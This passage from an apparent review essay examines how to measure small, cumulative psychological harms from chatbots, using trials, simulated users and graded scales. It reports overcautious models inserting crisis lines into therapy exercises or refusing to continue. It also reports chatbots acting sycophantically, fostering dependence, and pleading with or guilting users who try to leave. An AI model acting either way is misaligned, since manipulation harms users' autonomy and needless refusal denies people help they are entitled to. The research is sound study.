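Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline. People form movements, change laws and refuse to use technologies, so a society is unlikely to slide toward disaster without resisting. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it is a little unfair to both papers, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and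 explain why they think it would fail. Jedlička also thinks that people's expectations about AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology itself does, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

### The comparison with social media

In their October 2026 paper on accumulative risk, Li and colleagues look for evidence in a technology that people have already used for years. They warn against "trajectory neglect", the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use because safety assessments focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. Unlike a dangerous answer, a user's gradual loss of interest in other opinions leaves no record that a tester can copy and show to a colleague, and it may have several causes.

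Research on social media suggests three main lessons. First, posts that are each acceptable can together expose a user to a narrow range of opinion, so checking posts one by one is not enough. Second, feedback can change how people behave later. In one study, users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. Third, averages can hide differences between people. In a study of adolescents, social media use was associated with feeling better for some, feeling worse for others, and little or no change for the rest.

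Li and colleagues hypothesize that conversational AI might have stronger effects than a social media feed, because it can write a new answer to a user's exact objection and may remember what she said last month. The most direct evidence they cite is a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which three weeks of talking to a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real social interactions.

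The comparison between social media and chatbots is more useful for deciding what to measure than for proving harm. The study of adolescents found associations, which do not establish that social media caused the changes in mood. The study of outrage measured what people wrote, not how angry they felt. Even strong evidence that social media harms people would not show that chatbots do.

Fearnley and colleagues also treat social media as a precedent, because concern about its psychological risks helped bring about new regulation. They would extend AI safety to psychological harm but not to "systemic" harms such as the erosion of democratic norms, which they think current safety methods cannot assess. That limit would exclude most of the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. This division of work is reasonable if someone other than safety engineers is watching for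 systemic harms.

### Benefits, adaptation and replacement

Small benefits add up too. The water in Parfit's desert is a benefit, and in the invented example, a chatbot that made everyone 0.1 standard deviations better would prevent 490,000 cases among 100 million users. Anyone who counts every slight loss of judgment must also count every form that a chatbot helped someone fill in and every worry it settled, and the total could be a net harm or a net benefit.

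People also adapt, so repeated exposure alone is not enough to produce a large harm. If each week of use makes someone worse by 0.01 standard deviations and none of the effect fades, they will be a full standard deviation worse after 100 weeks. If a tenth of the accumulated effect fades each week, the total will level off at 0.1. Researchers therefore need to measure how quickly an effect fades. In the British experiments on political persuasion, participants kept about 40% of the change in their opinions after a month. Other effects, such as losing a friend who has stopped calling, may last longer.

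Time with a chatbot also replaces time spent on something else, which may have been worse. In the Canadian experiment with first-semester students, texting a fellow student eased loneliness but chatting with an AI did not. The same chatbot conversation might therefore leave a user lonelier if she would otherwise have called a friend, but make no difference to one who would have spent the evening alone. An evaluator adding up harm across millions of users has to estimate how many are in each group.

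Measures that apply to everyone also have small downsides that add up. *Combating Disease Mongering* notes that Rose himself warned that each person has only a small chance of benefiting from such measures, while everyone is exposed to the side effects, which can include anxiety and being treated as a patient. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications were rare. A reminder to take a break from a chatbot is much safer than a drug, but if it took each of 100 million users two seconds a day, they would lose about 56,000 hours a day in total.

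## Ways of measuring harm below the thresholds and their costs

Evaluators can use several methods to look for harm below the clinical, numerical and legal thresholds. The table compares five that give a number or a grade instead of a yes or no.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded severity scale | Conversations, and a description of each level | The share of conversations at each level | Raters disagree, especially about borderline cases |
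| Counting behaviours | Replies, and a list of behaviours such as guilt trips | How often a model does each one | The count doesn't show whether anyone was affected |
| Simulated users | A profile for an AI that plays the user | How a model's replies change over many turns | The AI may not act like a real user |
| Long randomized trial | Volunteers, and two versions of a chatbot | The average effect of the difference between versions | It needs many people and can miss harm to a few |
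| Asking about regret | Users, some time after they acted | The share who wish they had acted differently | It misses losses that people don't notice |

### Grades and counts

A graded scale keeps information that a single threshold loses. Anthropic's four-level scale, for example, distinguishes a user who occasionally asks Claude what is right from one who relies on it for moral judgment.

The main difficulty is getting people to agree on the grades. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, had an AI judge grade chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 for 13 mental health risks, including inviting dependence. A group of 27 clinicians also rated how concerning some of the replies were. Two clinicians' ratings of the same replies correlated at only 0.41. The AI judge's grades correlated slightly better with individual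 clinicians' ratings, at 0.49, but this is not a demanding test because the clinicians disagreed so much with each other.

Grades are also hard to add up, because nobody has shown that three replies graded 2 do as much harm as one graded 6. A model that is slightly clingy with everyone could have the same average as one that is very clingy with a few people and fine with the rest. Reporting the share of replies at each grade avoids this problem.

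Counting specific behaviours is usually easier, since raters are more likely to agree on whether a chatbot asked someone to stay than on how harmful that was. But in Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, the frequency of manipulative tactics was a poor guide to how many people changed their minds. Dependence-building behaviour is also hard to assess by counting, because the same sentence can help one user and harm another. For example, "I'm always here if you want to talk" may comfort a widower awake at night but make a teenager less likely to phone a friend.

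A count can also become less useful once developers train against it. A model might stop begging users to stay but learn to end every reply with an intriguing question. Reducing one risk can also increase another. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that making a model more empathetic so that it is less likely to help with something dangerous might make people more dependent on it.

### Simulated users

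Many evaluators have an AI play the user so they can study how harm builds up without reading private conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues created 30 simulated users by pairing each of five vulnerabilities, such as depression and insecure attachment, with each of six things a user might want, such as reassurance or closeness. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, which produced 810 conversations of up to 10 turns.

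Replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, and they did so earlier and more sharply when users sought dependence on the chatbot. The researchers then replaced the first reply graded 7 or higher in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue from there. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the original. Nobody could run this experiment on a real conversation, because a person can't go back and have it again.

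But the simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, so part of the rise may come from their pushing harder. The scores are evidence of what a chatbot can be pushed into doing, but a poor guide to how often that happens. They also depend on which models play the user and the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 for concerning behaviour when Claude models played both roles and 1.9 when GPT-5 did, though it had the best score in both cases.

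Results so far on whether simulated users behave like people are discouraging. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) started from a study in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. On college mathematics, people relied on confidently worded answers 90% of the time and on hesitant ones 15% of the time. When Wang and Hu gave language models the same kind of choice, one relied on the hesitant mathematics answers 83% of the time, and another never relied on any answer.

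Across all subjects and confidence levels, even the closest model's predictions were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It also predicted differences in reliance between subjects less accurately than a rule that assumed there were none. Wang and Hu tested only older open models, so newer ones may do better.

Other comparisons of simulated users with people have found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 AI simulators and found that the simulators cooperated too readily, showed too little realistic frustration and gave overly positive feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users did worst as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

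Errors in how simulated users behave matter for tests of emotional dependence, because a real user may get bored, tell the chatbot to be less sentimental, or end the conversation. Simulations are most useful for finding failures cheaply and comparing models, and they are least suited to estimating how many people a chatbot harms.

### How many people a trial needs

A randomized trial measures real people, but it needs a lot of them to detect a small effect. To compare two equal groups on one outcome, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each:

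*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. Halving *d* quadruples the number of people needed.

| Difference to detect, in standard deviations | People needed per group | People to recruit per group if 63% drop out |
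|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 470 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 4,200 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 17,000 |

Even the smallest of these differences could matter, because a shift of 0.05 in everyone's distress could put an extra 280,000 of 100 million users over a diagnostic threshold.

The dropout rate in the last column comes from *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study that surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached only 439 of them about a year later. Those who dropped out may have got worse, or they may have lost interest and be fine. The researchers corrected for dropout statistically, but such corrections rest on assumptions that are hard to check. Shorter studies lose fewer people. Kirk and colleagues asked one group to talk to a model once and return a month later, and 87% came back.

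*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. In one group the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, in another it had details from a survey, and in the third it had neither. The researchers planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 with 90% power after correcting for multiple tests. Even if they find no difference between groups, an effect of 0.05 or 0.1 could still exist.

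After the five days, people in the memory group and the group with no personalisation were less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than before. This resembles what happened to Ruth, the invented user who now consults a chatbot instead of her friends. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the change may have had another cause, such as spending five days thinking about their relationships.

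Money is not the main obstacle for a large developer. At the rates Akbulut and colleagues paid, a five-day trial with two groups of 6,300 people would cost about $56 per participant, or about $700,000 in total payments. Researchers can also measure everyone before and after the trial, which cuts the number of participants needed by about half if the two measurements have a correlation of 0.7.

Time is a bigger problem, because developers replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, updated it in October and released GPT-5.1 in November. A year-long trial of the August model would have finished long after most people had stopped using it. Updates can also change the behaviour that researchers want to study. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the August model's replies got worse as the conversation went on, while the October model's replies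 stayed more stable.

Researchers can partly keep their results from going out of date by testing a feature instead of a product. Kirk and colleagues varied how friendly a single model was, and their findings about friendliness may still apply when that model is obsolete.

Developers could also use the A/B tests they already run. A sample of 12,600 people is about one in 63,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025. Besides tracking how much people use the product, OpenAI could ask consenting users about their friendships and decisions a month later. However, OpenAI would see the results first and could withhold bad ones.

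### Asking users later

Asking people whether they regret what they did lets them judge the outcome by their own standards. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they regretted any information they had shared or decisions they had made during the study, and found no significant difference between the groups. But they asked at the end of the fifth session, when few people would have had time to see how things turned out. It would be better to ask months later whether people followed the advice and would do so again. Researchers would also need a comparison group who took advice from friends, because people regret following friends' advice too.

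Regret is still an incomplete measure. Someone who left her husband on a chatbot's advice has a strong motive to believe she was right. People may also fail to notice changes in their own behaviour. In the same trial, people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations increased their personal disclosures faster than the others, but didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. Ruth would probably report no regret, because she likes the arrangement and doesn't know what she would have decided herself.

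### Linking donated chats to health outcomes

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin (2026) argues that transcripts are not enough to assess a chatbot's effect on mental health. Two people can write similar messages while one is calm and the other is close to a crisis. Psychiatrists sometimes find that their highest-risk patients say the least, while a patient whose speech is disorganized may be no danger to anyone.

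Morrin therefore wants researchers to ask people, after short conversations, how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. The researchers would then find out how those people slept that night and what they did afterwards.

For more serious cases, clinicians would report episodes in which they suspect a chatbot played a part and invite patients to donate their chats. With consent, researchers would link the chats to health records, including hospital admissions, use of mental health law, changes in medication and self-harm. The purpose is to move "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". Participants could also join supervised experiments that compare chatbot settings, such as levels of sycophancy.

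Linking chats to outcomes could show whether replies that break a safety policy come before bad outcomes, which developers' own tests leave open. But clinicians' reports start with people who became ill. To find out how those people's chats differed, researchers would also need donated chats from similar people who stayed well, and people willing to donate may be unusual.

Health records also mostly contain problems serious enough for someone to seek treatment. The linked data could reveal which mild signs tend to come before a crisis, but Ruth's records would contain nothing, so the questions after each conversation are more promising for people like her. Morrin proposes anonymization, secure research environments and strict access controls, which are essential because few kinds of data are as sensitive as private conversations combined with psychiatric history.

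### What affective safety would add

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, June 2026) proposes the term "affective safety" for the risks that AI poses because people have emotions. It counts as harm any effect that damages a person's psychological wellbeing, emotional autonomy, ability to manage their emotions or ability to act as themselves, "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual".

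They ask evaluators to add three things:

- tests over many turns that can detect cumulative effects on relationships
- guides for labelling emotions that researchers have validated in different cultures
- measures of dependency and lost autonomy that work on a large scale

The second request is based on evidence that language models tend to attribute sadness to women and anger to men in identical situations. An automated grader with this bias could miss distress in one group and exaggerate it in another.

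Ifländer and colleagues also want evaluators to consider people who never used the chatbot. Ruth's two friends, for example, have lost some of her company, and an evaluator who studied only Ruth and her chatbot would not count that loss.

The paper does not supply the new measures, and some of the harms it describes would be very hard to measure. One is "affective self-alienation", in which a person's emotional reactions gradually come to reflect the chatbot's influence but still feel like her own. If she says she is happy with how she has changed, an evaluator can't easily distinguish this from an ordinary change that a new friend or a good novel might cause. One possible test is to ask her, after a month without the chatbot, whether she still endorses the change.

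### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. A concept creeps vertically when people apply it to milder cases, and horizontally when they apply it to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against someone less powerful. The term later expanded vertically to include unintentional or one-off acts, and horizontally to include adults at work and online behaviour.

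Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the concept of safety has also expanded. Compared with traditional safety engineering, AI safety has expanded vertically to include emotional wellbeing, and horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk. By this argument, people who want AI safety to focus on human extinction are also defending an expanded concept.

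Wider concepts of harm can draw attention to suffering that people used to ignore. Fearnley and Habli add that wider concepts push developers to specify which harms they have dealt with, and for whom. But widening a concept can also lead people to treat everyday experience as pathology and to take severe cases less seriously. Companies can also use a wider concept to mislead the public, by presenting a general improvement in a model's abilities as an advance in safety.

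Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the expansion is progress overall, and concept creep is not in itself an argument against a wider definition. Cyberbullying was new, but it could hurt a child as badly as bullying at school. A better test of a wider definition is whether the new cases set back someone's interests in the way the old ones did. Graded scales let evaluators include mild cases without treating them as severe, but only if the evaluators report the grades. A headline that 76% of users are "dependent" is misleading if most of them are only mildly dependent.

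### Adults who choose companionship

Looking for milder and rarer harms produces many false alarms, as the base rates for psychosis show. Some measures would also flag things that few people consider harmful. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a follow-up to the three-week trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming, so an evaluator who treated every habit as harm would have to rate them as more harmful than the chatbot.

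Even a correct alarm may concern something the user has chosen. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes chatbot users whom other researchers call "satisfied dependents", who report less loneliness than others but score higher on problematic use. Suppose one of them is a divorced man who talks to his companion chatbot every evening, knows it is a program and would otherwise watch television. Stopping him for his own good would be paternalistic, and he could reasonably say that the score misrepresents his life.

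A choice is good evidence of what someone wants only if nobody has interfered with it. Some companion apps use guilt or curiosity to keep people who are trying to leave. Heavy use is also weaker evidence that a chatbot is good for someone if they come to want it more while enjoying it less, as some people did in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

This reply supports restricting manipulative tactics but not preventing companionship. Ifländer and colleagues go further and argue that safeguards would have to stop emotional attachments from forming, because telling people that they are talking to a machine does little to change their feelings. For adults who want a companion, that would remove the benefit along with the risk. Banning chatbots from pleading with users who say goodbye would interfere much less, since it protects the user's stated wish to leave, and regulators could enforce it without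 deciding whether AI companionship is good for people.

### When safety training gets in the way of support

Caution can also do harm by depriving people of help. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which one session with a specialized chatbot reduced distress after a week more than questionnaires alone did. The benefit seemed to persist, though more weakly, after a month. If a chatbot sent every heartbroken user to a therapist instead, those users would miss this benefit, and many would never book an appointment.

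In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training can make models worse at therapy. They tested four models on 250 artificial scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient deliberately relives a traumatic memory, and the therapist holds off on soothing them, because soothing them too early would reinforce their habit of avoiding the memory.

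In one scenario, a client reliving a car crash describes sitting frozen in front of oncoming traffic. The reference answer is only a request for a distress rating. Qwen 3.5 instead told the client they were safe and should breathe slowly, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also mentioned emergency services and a crisis line. The AI judges flagged 274 cases in which models added crisis resources to an exercise where they did not belong. In 49 cases, Gemini treated the memory as a present emergency. It told one client recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

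The researchers also tried 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the model helps a client challenge an unhelpful thought. All four models did well. The researchers then added language such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" to 29 exercises about everyday matters like housework. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted safety messages in 31% of cases, up from under 1%, and GPT-OSS-20B left 29% of the exercises incomplete, up from 8%. Qwen and Gemini were almost unaffected, so safety training does not always interfere with these exercises.

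The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. No clinicians checked the scores, no patients took part, and the AI judges often disagreed about whether a reply was therapeutically appropriate. Suhas BN and colleagues also didn't compare the same model before and after safety training, so they can only infer that the training caused the failures. Some of the replies scored as failures may have been appropriate. Many therapists would want to ask about safety if a client mentioned hurting themselves, and someone reliving an assault alone at night may need calming more than exposure. The study is better evidence that one rule can't suit both a general chatbot and a structured treatment.

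Morrin is also concerned about chatbots that abruptly refuse to continue once a user mentions suicide, and compares this to a therapist walking out of the room. In psychotherapy, ending treatment early is associated with poorer outcomes. Morrin accepts that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful, but it is a good reason to test both whether and how a chatbot ends a conversation.

### Monitoring more than one acts on

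A developer could respond to these drawbacks by setting a low bar for monitoring and a high one for intervention. It would record mild signs of dependence or deferred judgment but act only on serious ones. The records would help it check its bar for intervention, and false alarms would do much less damage because nobody would interrupt a user over them.

However, people who know that a company is monitoring them for signs of dependence may be less open with a chatbot, perhaps when they most need to talk. Studying anonymous samples protects privacy, but it prevents the developer from contacting someone who is getting worse. If the developer can identify her, it will find it hard to justify watching her decline without doing anything. Anonymous samples seem the better choice for mild signs, with a separate system for emergencies.

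Interventions also differ greatly in how much they burden the user. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that a classifier could detect early escalation and revise a risky reply before the user sees it. An unnecessary revision may affect the user little, while an unnecessary call to his emergency contact could humiliate him. More burdensome interventions should therefore require stronger evidence. Even a mild intervention needs testing, because a revision that calms one person could disrupt another's therapy.

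The biggest weakness of a high threshold is that diffuse harm may never reach it for any single user, so a developer would need a second threshold for the whole population. For example, it could commit to changing a new version if a trial shows that users' contact with friends falls by 0.1 standard deviations compared with the old one. It could then try a version that sometimes asks people like Ruth what their friends think, without diagnosing or interrupting anyone. The developer should make the commitment publicly before the trial, since a company that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that the results don't reach.
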